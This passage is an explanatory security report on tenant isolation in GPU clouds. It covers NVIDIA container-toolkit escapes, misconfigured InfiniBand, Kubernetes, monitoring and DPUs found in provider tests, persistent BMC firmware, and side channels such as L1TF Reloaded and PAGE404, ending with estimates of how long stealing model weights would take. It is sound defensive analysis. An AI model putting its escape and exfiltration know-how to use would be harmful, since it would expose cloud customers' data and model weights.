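This attack was much simpler than the one from 2024. It did not require replacing a folder at the right moment, and it gave full control of the host immediately. Wiz needed only three lines to define the image, not counting the hostile library. NVIDIA's fix stops such variables from reaching the hook.

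Some operators may have exposed themselves to NVIDIAScape by switching to the Container Device Interface (CDI) to avoid the earlier flaws. CDI, an alternative way of giving containers access to devices, bypassed the faulty code in CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359. But CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), which reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin, shows that NVIDIAScape did affect CDI, and that in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 it affected only CDI.

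| Flaw | Severity score | Vulnerable toolkit versions | Fixed in | Vulnerable GPU Operator versions | Fixed in | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) | up to 24.6.1 | 24.6.2 (incomplete) | 26 September 2024 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | up to 24.9.1 | 24.9.2 | 11 February 2025 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | 9.0 | up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | up to 25.3.0 | 25.3.1 | 15 July 2025 |

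Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable to NVIDIAScape too, but NVIDIA's bulletin names it as the version with the fix.

NVIDIA's July 2025 bulletin also covers CVE-2025-23267, a flaw in another hook, reported by two researchers at Huawei Cloud. Its severity score is 8.5, but the bulletin lists only data tampering and denial of service as possible results, not code execution on the host.

### What the escape reached at Replicate and DigitalOcean

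At Black Hat 2025, Ben-Sasson and Riancho of Wiz described using CVE-2024-0132 on Replicate and on Paperspace, DigitalOcean's GPU service. They presented the flaw as new, with no fix that either company could yet have installed. The two cases therefore show how far an attacker gets when a container's isolation fails without warning.

At Replicate, the researchers again uploaded a model in the Cog format. This time the escape gave them access to the node's files, which included the password to the Redis queue of customers' requests. They had lacked this password in their earlier attack. Replicate had newly encrypted its internal traffic, but the password was still readable on the node. The researchers say the data at risk included other people's prompts and the models' answers, for both public and private models, and that an attacker could have interfered with them.

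The escape at DigitalOcean gave the researchers much wider access, because the node held powerful Kubernetes credentials that let them list 727 nodes and retrieve stored secrets. The example in their slides uses Riancho's own container, so it does not show that they opened another customer's secrets. But they say an attacker could have reached customers' secrets, source code and models, which is believable given the strength of the credentials.

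The same escape had different consequences at the two providers because their nodes held different credentials. At Replicate the researchers describe a password for one central database, while at DigitalOcean they found credentials that worked across the cluster. Narrower permissions on Replicate's node seem to have helped protect models stored elsewhere on the platform, but not customers' conversations, because the password opened a queue that many customers shared. In both cases, the escape would also have exposed any model files belonging to other customers on the same node.

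Wiz says it found several vulnerable cloud providers, not only those in Ben-Sasson and Riancho's cases. It says that in some cases the flaw let an attacker take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers, but it does not say in how many.

### New flaws and late updates in 2026

On 1 July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw like the one from 2024, though the public description is too short to show how similar the two mistakes are. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.5 and the affected versions as the toolkit up to 1.19.0 and the GPU Operator up to 26.3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version and offers no satisfactory workaround for those who cannot update.

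Fixes often reach users late because they pass through other companies' products. Amazon Linux received the fix for this flaw on 20 July, nearly three weeks after NVIDIA's announcement, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). *Security update for nvidia-container-toolkit* (2025), from SUSE, which makes a version of Linux for businesses, shows a much longer delay. Released in November 2025, it still lists CVE-2024-0132 among the flaws it corrects, 14 months after NVIDIA's first fix.

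Providers can also be slow to install fixes. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report on tests that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, ran on GPU clouds between April and July 2026. To test for NVIDIAScape, they built a harmless container image that leaves a marker if the vulnerable hook loads the image's library. The hook loaded it on several providers' machines, at least eight months after NVIDIA released the fix. The testers escaped from their container and became root on the virtual machine that hosted it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine.

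SemiAnalysis does not name these providers or say how many there were, so the test cannot show how common the problem is. The firm rates GPU clouds and sells research about the industry, and the article's title is not neutral. But customers can easily check the finding on a rented GPU machine, because SemiAnalysis has published its test as a free tool. It says the providers it tested have either confirmed repairs in writing or let it verify them.

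The providers in SemiAnalysis's test were running software with a well-publicized vulnerability. That is harder to excuse than the flaws at Replicate and DigitalOcean, which were exposed before a fix existed. Customers were unlikely to notice, because many hosting services don't let them see which version of the toolkit the provider uses.

### A container with and without a virtual machine around it

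The toolkit's privileges extend only as far as the operating system it runs on. On a physical server without a hypervisor, an escape gives the attacker control of the whole machine. If the provider runs the container inside a virtual machine, the toolkit runs there too, and the attacker gains control of only that virtual machine. To go further, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or in something else outside the virtual machine.

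Virtual machines protect customers from each other only if each customer has a separate one. SemiAnalysis considers the virtual machines in its test a successful second layer of protection, but it does not say whether they also ran other customers' containers. The table shows why this matters.

| Arrangement | What an escape gives the attacker | What still protects other customers |
|---|---|---|
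| Several customers' containers on one physical server | The whole server, including the other containers | Nothing on that server |
| Several customers' containers in one virtual machine | The virtual machine, including the other containers | The hypervisor, but only for customers in other virtual machines |
| One customer's containers in each virtual machine | A virtual machine with only the attacker's own work in it | The hypervisor, for everyone else |

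The last arrangement is the safest, but it can still fail if the provider leaves powerful credentials where an attacker can reach them, as Microsoft did in Azurescape. DigitalOcean's credentials would have been just as dangerous inside a virtual machine.

The toolkit's flaws do not affect the hypervisor. Hypervisors can also fail, however, and Nanos and colleagues include breakouts from virtual machines as well as containers in the overall results of their 2026 tests.

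Keeping the toolkit up to date would not prevent every container escape. *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* (Velasco) describes three flaws in runc, which starts containers whether or not they use a GPU. Two of them also involved replacing a file with a link so that a trusted program would open whatever the link pointed to.

The shared kernel is another weak point. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. Probably only a small fraction of these would let an attacker out of a container, and Depthfirst has security products to sell. But an attacker needs only one that the provider has not yet patched. Experts quoted in the article recommend running untrusted programs in microVMs,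 which are very small virtual machines that start quickly.

Wiz's Black Hat slides recommend both virtual machines and gVisor as stronger barriers, even though Wiz had shown that the 2024 flaw affected gVisor. The escapes are a better argument for virtual machines than for gVisor, at least on hosts with NVIDIA GPUs.

Without virtual machines, a container escape puts other customers at risk only if they share the physical server. According to SemiAnalysis, leading AI developers generally rent clusters of physical servers for themselves, so no other customer's container runs on their machines. An escape can still happen if they run a container image from an outside source or let their own users run code on the servers that hold the model weights. A smaller developer that uploads its model to a hosting platform has less control, because the platform decides which other customers' containers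 run on the same machine and whether a virtual machine separates them.

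## Shared networks, storage and management systems in GPU clouds

A developer that rents whole servers does not have to worry about another customer's container escaping onto them. But those servers still connect to networks, storage and management systems that the provider shares among its tenants, and another customer may have used the same servers a week earlier. These shared systems matter especially at neoclouds, which mainly rent out GPUs for AI work, because most neoclouds give customers root access to dedicated machines.

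A server in a GPU cluster typically connects to three networks, according to Oracle's description of its own clusters. The front-end network links it to storage, other cloud services and the internet. The back-end network carries data between servers at very high speed, because the work of training a large model is spread over many machines. A third network, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, connects GPUs directly within a server or a small group of servers. The provider also needs systems to control and monitor this equipment.

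### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 providers

SemiAnalysis found NVIDIAScape still working on rented machines during a wider survey. From April to July 2026, it tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and looked more briefly at many others. The providers supplied the clusters. The testers used only the access an ordinary customer gets, and interviewed providers and their customers about what they could not examine this way. They looked for configuration mistakes and published vulnerabilities, some more than three years old.

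Nanos and colleagues could see information about other tenants on various providers' systems through open management networks, poorly separated front-end and back-end networks, storage servers and monitoring dashboards. Badly configured Kubernetes services let them read other tenants' data, and at one provider they ran code in a second tenant that they also owned. The customers whose information they could see included banks, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. They also report breakouts from virtual machines but give no worked example.

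The survey can't show how common these faults are. The article names few of the 25 providers and does not say how many had each fault, and the sample was not random. Providers may have prepared their test clusters with extra care, in which case ordinary customers' clusters could be worse, but at least one provider blamed a fault on rushing to get machines ready for the test. SemiAnalysis also sells research about these companies. Most of what it found was metadata, such as machine and project names, and it does not report copying anyone's model weights.

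SemiAnalysis gave providers 90 days to fix the flaws, and none missed the deadline. Some were slow or confrontational, so SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors about the problems. For some of the fixes, the only evidence is the provider's own statement.

### How an InfiniBand network separates tenants

Many GPU clusters use InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, as their back-end network. It supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server move data directly into another's memory, including the GPU memory that holds a running model's weights. Oracle points out that InfiniBand's designers assumed users sharing a machine would not attack one another.

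A central program called the subnet manager configures every switch and network adapter. It divides the network into partitions, and each packet carries a 16-bit partition key, or P_Key. Fifteen of the bits identify the partition, and the other shows whether the sender is a full or a limited member. Any two members of a partition can communicate unless both are limited. The receiving adapter drops any packet whose key does not match, and so does the switch if the operator has turned on its checks.

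Every device also belongs to a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach it. This is safe if tenants' servers are limited members, because they can then contact the manager but not each other. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends limited membership, but NVIDIA's management software makes servers full members unless the operator changes the setting. An operator can therefore give every tenant a private partition and still leave all the tenants connected through the default one.

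Other keys protect the network's management:

- The M_Key stops anyone who does not know it from changing a device's settings.
- The SA_Key protects sensitive requests to the network's directory, such as adding or deleting records.
- The VS_Key protects NVIDIA's diagnostic tools.

NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* describes these keys as access tokens that play no part in encryption. Yet when NVIDIA announced a set of ready-made security profiles, it claimed that partitions keep tenants "cryptographically and logically separated". The first description is more useful to a customer because it makes clear that a partition does not encrypt data. The separation depends on hardware checking the right keys.

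Oracle's set-up shows how much work this takes when tenants have root. Its adapters accept only signed firmware, so a tenant can't remove the partition check, and its switches repeat the check. A tenant with root can still change an adapter's identification number to impersonate another server. Oracle therefore gives the subnet manager a map of which adapter belongs at each switch port, and the manager shuts down any port that doesn't match. Each device has its own management key, which changes daily, and the firmware stops tenants' servers from sending subnet-manager commands. This is Oracle's account of its own product, but the company also says its engineers found so little practical guidance that they joined the trade association behind InfiniBand to get the specifications.

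### A default partition with 532 visible endpoints

One provider had created a separate partition for SemiAnalysis's cluster but left full membership of the default partition active. It had also set the SA_Key incorrectly. The testers used a standard diagnostic tool to list 532 hostnames and endpoints, including those of other customers and the provider's internal partitions.

The testers stopped there, so they proved that the network's directory was exposed but not that they could have read anyone's data. To use RDMA against another customer's server, an attacker would also have needed the separate keys that protect its memory. But the partition should have prevented any contact between the two, and it no longer did so reliably.

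SemiAnalysis told the provider to delete the default partition key and change the SA_Key. Oracle and NVIDIA instead keep the default partition, because the subnet manager needs it, but restrict tenants to limited membership. SemiAnalysis may have already published this case. In April 2026, a provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or reword a sentence about visible endpoints, arguing that the sentence could damage the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the date of the test to November. If the two cases are the same, the incident happened before the 2026 survey.

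At another provider, the testers found no M_Key, and their servers were again full members of the default partition. The testers could see 80 machines on the network, but their own four could not reach one another over InfiniBand. The provider said it had not finished setting up the cluster.

NVIDIA acknowledges that InfiniBand's isolation features "remain underutilized" and says this is because people understand InfiniBand less well than Ethernet. Its new profiles let an operator apply a tested group of settings with one click. They should prevent mistakes like these, unless the operator picks the profile meant for a single tenant.

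### Storage on a shared network

A provider can separate tenants' storage by giving each tenant its own virtual network to the storage servers, and by having those servers check which volumes the tenant may open. SemiAnalysis found that some storage servers did not enforce volume permissions correctly. Elsewhere, it found that customers could get from the virtual network to the underlying physical network, where the virtual network's restrictions no longer applied.

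Nanos and colleagues list both faults as ways to see metadata but do not describe a specific case, so it is unclear whether the testers could also have opened files. Of the gaps in the survey, this one matters most to model owners, because shared storage often holds complete copies of the weights.

### A monitoring token for every tenant

Providers collect measurements and logs from their machines and show customers the parts that concern them. One provider in the survey stored this information in Prometheus, an open-source monitoring database, and displayed it in Grafana, an open-source dashboard program. SemiAnalysis's first dashboard showed its own four machines and, by mistake, one belonging to another customer.

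After reporting this, the testers found that the dashboard fetched its data with a token that could read every tenant's logs and metrics. The provider separated tenants only when it displayed the results. The testers then queried Prometheus directly and received information about all the provider's customers, including banks, telecoms companies, research institutes and the intelligence agency.

The information included how busy each customer's GPUs were, the names of its projects, how much storage each folder used and how many requests its models were answering. Some tenants resold GPUs, and the testers could see those tenants' customers too. The provider fixed the problem within a week, and SemiAnalysis verified the fix.

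Like the Cosmos Master Key, the token was a platform-wide credential, but it was much less powerful because it gave access only to monitoring data. That data contains no model weights, though it could still help a thief choose a target because it shows who runs large models and roughly where their biggest files are. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) advises providers to separate tenants in the monitoring database itself, so that a mistake in a dashboard cannot expose another tenant's data.

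### From a shared Kubernetes cluster to another tenant's machine

The most serious case involved vCluster, a program that gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane inside a larger cluster. The provider had chosen vCluster's Shared Nodes mode, in which tenants' containers run on the same pool of machines, instead of Private Nodes, which gives each tenant its own machines.

The testers first noticed that they could see the names of other tenants' namespaces and details of the physical machines. They then found three further faults:

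- The software across the cluster was more than two years out of date.
- The network rules did not block traffic between tenants by default.
- The kubelet, the management agent on each node, was reachable from the public internet.

Together these gave them three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in that tenant's environment. They built one of the three in an afternoon. To avoid attacking a real customer, they asked the provider for a second tenant and broke into it from the first.

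One real tenant on the cluster was a well-known company that sells access to open-weight AI models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and might also have changed the models' answers, which is dangerous when the user is a coding agent that runs whatever commands it receives. The users had no way of knowing that the cloud provider's network rules were faulty. The models' weights were hardly worth stealing because they were already public, but a private model on the same machines would have been at serious risk of theft.

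SemiAnalysis followed up several times over a few months before the provider fixed the cluster, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations. The company behind vCluster replied on 10 September that the provider had not followed its documentation when deploying the product. In that documentation, the company instructs operators to use Private Nodes when tenants need strong isolation. It said a separate control plane stops tenants from interfering with each other's settings but does not prevent a container escape on a shared node. Even with Private Nodes, the provider must put each tenant's machines on a separate network.

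SemiAnalysis agrees that the provider went against vCluster's guidance. But Private Nodes became generally available only in August 2025, and a provider whose software was more than two years old in mid-2026 may well have built its cluster before then. vCluster says that it originally designed the product for use inside large companies, and that CoreWeave, a large neocloud, used Shared Nodes for its first service before spending years building its own replacement. vCluster also sells tools for setting up Private Nodes, so it stands to profit from its advice, though the advice seems sound.

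This case clearly meets the definition of a cross-tenant flaw because the provider chose the design, left the software unpatched and exposed the kubelets. Even a careful tenant could not have corrected any of this.

### The computer inside the network card

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Cloud providers use it to run the firewall and virtual network outside the server, so that a tenant with root on the server can't change the rules the way researchers did in ChaosDB. NVIDIA's reference design for GPU clouds calls for the company's BlueField DPU, so these cards are common at neoclouds.

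The protection fails if the server can control the card. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes BlueField's default DPU mode as "host-trusted", meaning whoever administers the server can also manage the card. That makes sense in a company's own data centre, but in a GPU cloud the tenant is often the server's administrator, so the default lets tenants manage the card that is supposed to contain them.

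In this mode, a direct link called RShim connects the server to the card's processor, and NVIDIA documents a procedure for the server to install a complete new system on the card over this link. NVIDIA also offers a Zero Trust mode, in which the provider can close the link and stop the server from replacing the card's firmware. The provider has to switch this mode on, and a tenant cannot then switch it off from the server.

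SemiAnalysis checked for the link at only a handful of providers and found it on at least one server. It does not report using the link to take over the card, so it did not demonstrate a working attack. In the setup described in NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, each card handles only the virtual networks of tenants on its own server. A tenant who had taken over the card would therefore still have to use it to get into other tenants' networks. That could be easy if the provider relies on the cards alone to keep those networks apart.

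NVIDIA is extending the same idea to the back-end network. In a newer design called BlueField Astra, the DPU also controls the cards that connect servers to one another, and the tenant's operating system cannot change the cards' settings. This should remove one risk of giving tenants root access, but it makes DPU security even more important.

### Firmware that stays when the tenant leaves

Nearly every server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on its main board that lets the provider restart the server or reinstall its operating system remotely. The BMC has more control over the server than the server's own administrator does, and it can read the server's memory and files. A provider should block tenants from reaching it, both over the network and from inside the server. SemiAnalysis found providers that had left network access to it open.

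Reinstalling a server's operating system does not replace the BMC's firmware, which is software stored on the BMC itself. In February 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium demonstrated a resulting flaw that it called Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server (a physical machine without the provider's hypervisor) from IBM's SoftLayer cloud and noted the serial numbers. They made a harmless one-bit change to a comment in the BMC's firmware and added an administrator to the BMC. They then returned the server and rented others from a different account until they got the same one again.

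IBM had removed the extra administrator account but not the altered firmware. A real attacker could have used the same method to leave a backdoor in the next customer's server. The BMC's root password was also unchanged, and its logs still showed the previous tenant's activity.

IBM issued a firmware update and rated the flaw as low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server’s BMC component*. Eclypsium rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. IBM noted in a statement, which appears in Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019), that a BMC has little processing power and memory. Eclypsium replied that a BMC needs little of either to read the server's data and send it elsewhere. Eclypsium has the better argument, although it took no one's data in its experiment and showed only that a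 firmware change could survive.

Researchers have since found more flaws in BMCs. The SoftLayer server came from Supermicro, whose BMCs are supposed to reject firmware that Supermicro did not approve. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) recounts how a way around this check became public in January 2025 and how the security company Binarly then found that it could bypass the fix. Binarly (2025) also disclosed a second new flaw in the check. In June 2025, CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, another make of BMC software, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Eclypsium believes it was the first BMC flaw on the list. The listing covers servers in general and is not evidence of attacks between cloud tenants.

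A DPU raises the same problem, because its operating system is stored on the card and remains there when the provider reinstalls the server. Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the DPU's software and firmware between tenants. NVIDIA publishes a more detailed procedure for its Infra Controller, a program that prepares bare-metal servers for tenants. The table combines the steps in NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* with the exceptions in its *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup*.

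| What a tenant may leave behind | What the Infra Controller does | What depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the server's own drives | Erases the drives and holds the server back if this fails | The operator can approve exceptions |
| Data in main memory | Checks that the server has a memory-overwrite setting turned on | Cutting the power completely is an optional manual step |
| Network access | Removes the tenant's settings and waits for the DPU to confirm that it has left the tenant's networks | No exception listed |
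| Altered firmware | Checks the firmware and compares its version with the site's standard | Reinstalling all firmware is an optional manual step |
| Altered software that runs at start-up | Compares measurements of the start-up process with expected values | The operator must turn this check on |

The procedure also blocks communication from the server to its BMC while a tenant is using the machine, which should make an attack like Cloudborne much harder to start. If a tenant still manages to alter the firmware, the later checks may miss it. Comparing version numbers would probably not have caught Eclypsium's altered firmware, since editing a comment need not change the version number. Measuring the start-up process is a stronger check, but NVIDIA leaves it off by default.

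A developer that rents used servers for a few weeks at a time depends on the provider to clean them thoroughly, whereas the first tenant of a newly built cluster does not. The renter can ask whether the provider reinstalls the BMC and DPU firmware between tenants, but usually cannot check the answer.

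## Leaks through shared processors and GPUs

Data can leak from one tenant to another even if the provider's software all works as designed, because the tenants use the same chips. Isolation rules control which memory a program may read but not how long a read takes, which depends partly on what other programs on the same hardware are doing. An attacker can therefore learn about another tenant by timing its own work. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a simple case in which an attacker tries many inputs, times each response and works out a secret one character at a time.

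Attacks on shared hardware differ greatly in what they give the attacker:

- Some side channels reveal only activity, such as when a neighbour's model is running and for how long.
- Other side channels reveal the contents of memory, byte by byte.
- A covert channel uses similar effects to send a message. It needs a program on the victim's side that sends the data on purpose, so the attacker must already have got one in.
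- A hardware fault changes the victim's data without revealing it.

In all these cases the attacker has to share hardware with the victim, usually by renting part of the same server. A developer that rents whole servers for its models avoids most of this risk on those servers, but it may still keep passwords and keys on smaller virtual machines that share a server with other customers.

### How a processor's guesses expose memory

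When a program is waiting for a value from memory, a modern processor guesses what the program will do next and starts doing it. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in its cache, a small and very fast memory. Cached data arrives sooner, so an attacker can tell what is in the cache by timing how long data takes to arrive. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how to make a victim's program load secrets during a wrong guess and then recover them through this timing.

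L1TF, another flaw from 2018, affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. A virtual machine keeps its own map of memory, and it can put any of the server's physical addresses in an entry and mark that entry invalid. The processor should not use an invalid entry, but it briefly uses whatever its innermost cache, the L1, holds for that address, even if the data belongs to the host or another customer.

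Cloud providers kept using these processors and tried to keep other customers' data out of the attacker's reach. Their hypervisors clear the L1 cache before a customer's virtual machine resumes. Each processor core can run two threads, so the hypervisors also stop two customers from using the same core at once. But the hypervisor itself can still run on one thread while an attacker runs on the other. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit this in practice.

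### L1TF Reloaded on Google Cloud and AWS

In 2025 VUSec, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, used an attack called L1TF Reloaded on two of the largest public clouds. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes the attack. It relies on ordinary code in KVM, the Linux hypervisor on which AWS and Google base their own. The code takes a number from the customer's virtual machine, checks that it is within the length of a list, and looks up that entry. If the processor wrongly predicts that the number will pass the check, it loads memory from far beyond the end of the list.

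This puts a secret into the cache but does not reveal it, so security researchers call such code a "half-Spectre" gadget and had considered it fairly harmless. But one of the attacker's threads made the hypervisor load the data, and the other used L1TF to read it from the cache they shared.

On Google Cloud, the researchers stole the private key of a web server in another virtual machine. Anyone with that key can impersonate the website. The attack read about one byte per second, succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts, and took 14.2 hours on average. Nearly 11 of those hours went to finding the hypervisor's list in the server's memory, while reading the key took about 24 minutes. Heavy activity from other virtual machines made little difference, and all ten attempts made during it succeeded.

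The researchers had permission from AWS and Google and rented whole servers so that no real customer was at risk. Both companies confirmed that their shared servers use the same hardware and software as the rented ones. The researchers put the attacker and the victim on the same server themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get a machine onto a chosen target's server or attack whichever customers happened to share its own.

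The attack also needs an old processor. Hertogh and colleagues estimated from public specifications that 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose Intel machine types and 4 of Google's 20 Intel machine types might run on affected processors. They could not find out how many servers this represents.

### Why the same attack failed to reach customers' data on AWS

On AWS, the researchers found the same vulnerable code and could read the hypervisor's own data. They could tell that the victims' virtual machines existed but could not read anything inside them. AWS keeps customers' memory out of the addresses its hypervisor can use, so even a wrong guess by the processor cannot load it. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi told AWS customers that their data was not at risk and they did not need to do anything. The researchers largely agreed, though they had not checked every place where customers'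 data might remain, such as the buffers that hold data on its way to a disk or network.

Google accepted that the attack was a direct threat to its customers. It paid VUSec more than $150,000, the highest reward its cloud programme had ever given, and introduced a protection similar to AWS's on the affected processors. Both companies also patched the faulty code. The evidence is unusually strong for a hardware attack, because both providers reproduced the attack on their own clouds.

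Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of experiments, even though Google had been watching for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. Clean monitoring records are therefore weak evidence that nobody else has used it.

### VMScape and newer processors

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, showed that similar attacks also work on newer hardware. Processors record where programs have recently jumped in their code and use this to predict the next jump. On every generation of AMD's Zen processors, including Zen 5, the predictor did not distinguish a customer's virtual machine from the host, according to the researchers' summary, quoted in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, a security mailing list post by Solar Designer (2025). A customer could therefore train the predictor to make wrong predictions for a program running on the host.

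Earlier fixes protected the core of the hypervisor but not QEMU, an ordinary program on the host that imitates disks and other devices for virtual machines. On a Zen 4 processor, the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second and exposed disk encryption keys, according to the paper's abstract, which Semiconductor Engineering reproduced. That is about 30 times as fast as L1TF Reloaded.

It is less clear that VMScape could expose another customer's data. A host normally runs a separate copy of QEMU for each virtual machine, so the attacker would read the memory of the copy that serves its own machine. This breaks the isolation between customer and host, and the host's secrets may help with a further attack. L1TF Reloaded, by contrast, took a key from a second virtual machine on a public cloud.

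The attack also depends on the hypervisor. It works against KVM with QEMU, but not against Xen, another widely used hypervisor. Olivier Lambert, quoted by Solar Designer, says that Xen handles a customer's requests to emulated devices less directly, so the emulation is much less likely to run on the same processor core as the customer's machine.

Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) said existing protections could address the problem and that Intel's engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them. Linux now clears the predictor after a customer's virtual machine runs and before QEMU continues. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists several affected Intel generations, including some recent ones, while the paper's abstract names only Coffee Lake.

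Cloud operators have to install this update themselves, and some may have heard about it late. Chip makers privately warn the developers of operating systems and hypervisors. Many people follow flaws in open-source software through the mailing list Solar Designer wrote to, but VMScape did not come up there until two months after it was published.

### Leftover data and flipped bits on GPUs

GPUs can also leak data, as the security company Trail of Bits showed in January 2024 when it disclosed LeftoverLocals. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small working memory between programs, so the next program could read what was left without measuring any timing. On one AMD graphics card, the researchers recovered enough data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They found no such leak on NVIDIA's GPUs, which most AI clouds use. Several of the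 affected manufacturers released fixes.

GPUHammer, published by University of Toronto researchers in July 2025, changed data instead of reading it. It used Rowhammer, a method that accesses certain rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. The researchers tested it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also rent out. By flipping a single bit in an image-recognition model's weights, they cut its accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. The attack requires two customers to share a GPU, and it damages the victim's results without copying the model's weights. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits but slows the GPU somewhat and uses some of its memory.

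### PAGE404: leaks between partitions of one chip

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) offers stronger isolation by dividing one GPU into partitions with separate hardware resources. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two leaks between partitions of a GH200, an NVIDIA module that joins a processor and a GPU.

The GPU on a GH200 can use data in the processor's main memory, but its own memory is faster. The chip therefore counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory and moves frequently used regions to the GPU's memory. All the partitions share only 256 counters. When one tenant uses many regions, it takes over counters that were tracking another tenant's regions. The second tenant can detect this because its own data then fails to move when it should.

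The researchers built a covert channel in which a sender in one partition took over counters to signal a 1 and stayed idle to signal a 0. A receiver in another partition got about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. A faster version reached 15,500 bits per second with an error rate of about 5%.

The second leak is in NVIDIA's driver, which moves the data for every partition. When the driver is busy with one tenant, another tenant's data takes longer to move. A covert channel based on these delays reached about 8,100 bits per second.

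The researchers also used the delays to spy on programs that were not cooperating. They could tell which of several language models a neighbour was running, with around 90% accuracy or more, and estimate how much text the model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They could also detect some activity of a tenant that was using only the processor. A company might learn from this which model its competitor runs and when, but not the text of a prompt or any of the model's weights.

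NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it did not consider them a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse and that customers who do not trust each other do not share NVLink, the fast connection that carries the data. The researchers replied that their attack does not require the two tenants to share that connection. They seem to be right, since the tenants share the counters and the driver anyway. NVIDIA's argument about severity is stronger. On the GH200, partitions are available only to containers that share one driver, and a provider that puts mutually distrusting customers in such containers faces a greater risk from a container escape, which could expose the data itself.

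### A timing channel between separate GPUs

Customers with separate GPUs can still share hardware, because GPUs in one server often access the same main memory through the same memory controller. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a program on one GPU repeatedly read its own data from main memory. The reads slowed down when a program on another GPU was using many different parts of that memory. The amount of data transferred mattered much less. A program that kept reusing a small area at the same transfer rate caused almost no delay.

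Two cooperating programs could send 20 bits per second this way with almost no errors. Against an unwilling victim, the researchers estimated the length of a language model's answers from how long each slowdown lasted. Their estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). For models whose refusals were short, they could also tell whether the model had refused, with up to 95.5% accuracy. Encrypting memory, as confidential computing does, would not obviously prevent this, because the attacker never reads the victim's data.

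The attack works only if the model constantly moves data to main memory, for instance because it does not fit on its GPU. A common production set-up, which moved data in short bursts, did not leak measurably. Even in favourable conditions, the full attack worked on only about two-thirds of newly started victim programs, because the attacker could not always tell where one answer ended and the next began. Providers can nearly eliminate the signal by assigning tenants to GPUs with different memory controllers.

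### How long it would take to steal a model

A large model with 500 billion parameters has one terabyte of weights if each parameter takes two bytes. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at PAGE404's 8,500 bits per second would take about 30 years. A 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds. The table applies the same calculation to the other channels and to an ordinary fast network connection.

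| Channel | Speed | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF Reloaded | about 1 byte per second | 32 seconds | about 32,000 years |
| VMScape | 32 bytes per second | 1 second | about 1,000 years |
| PAGE404, with a cooperating sender | 8,500 bits per second | 0.03 seconds | about 30 years |
| Separate GPUs, with a cooperating sender | 20 bits per second | 13 seconds | about 13,000 years |
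| Network connection | 10 gigabits per second | less than a microsecond | about 13 minutes |

These figures cover only the transfer. L1TF Reloaded took 14 hours to steal a 256-byte key, which would take just over four minutes to transfer at one byte per second. Most of the extra time was spent locating the hypervisor's list in memory, and finding the victim's machine and its web server took about three more hours. About half the bytes read on Google Cloud were wrong, so the researchers had to check their results.

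An attacker could also run many channels at once. With 1,000 pairs of senders and receivers, each sending a different part of the file, PAGE404's 30 years would shrink to about 11 days. But it would be very hard to get both a program inside the victim's environment and a rented partition beside it on 1,000 separate chips. Smaller models and compressed copies would take less time, though a single channel would still need years to send a tenth of a terabyte.

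### Why keys are the realistic target

A slow leak can be enough to steal a key, because keys are small. If the key works as a login for the storage service, the attacker can then download the weights over the network, in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A key that only decrypts the file is less useful by itself, because the attacker also needs a copy of the encrypted file.

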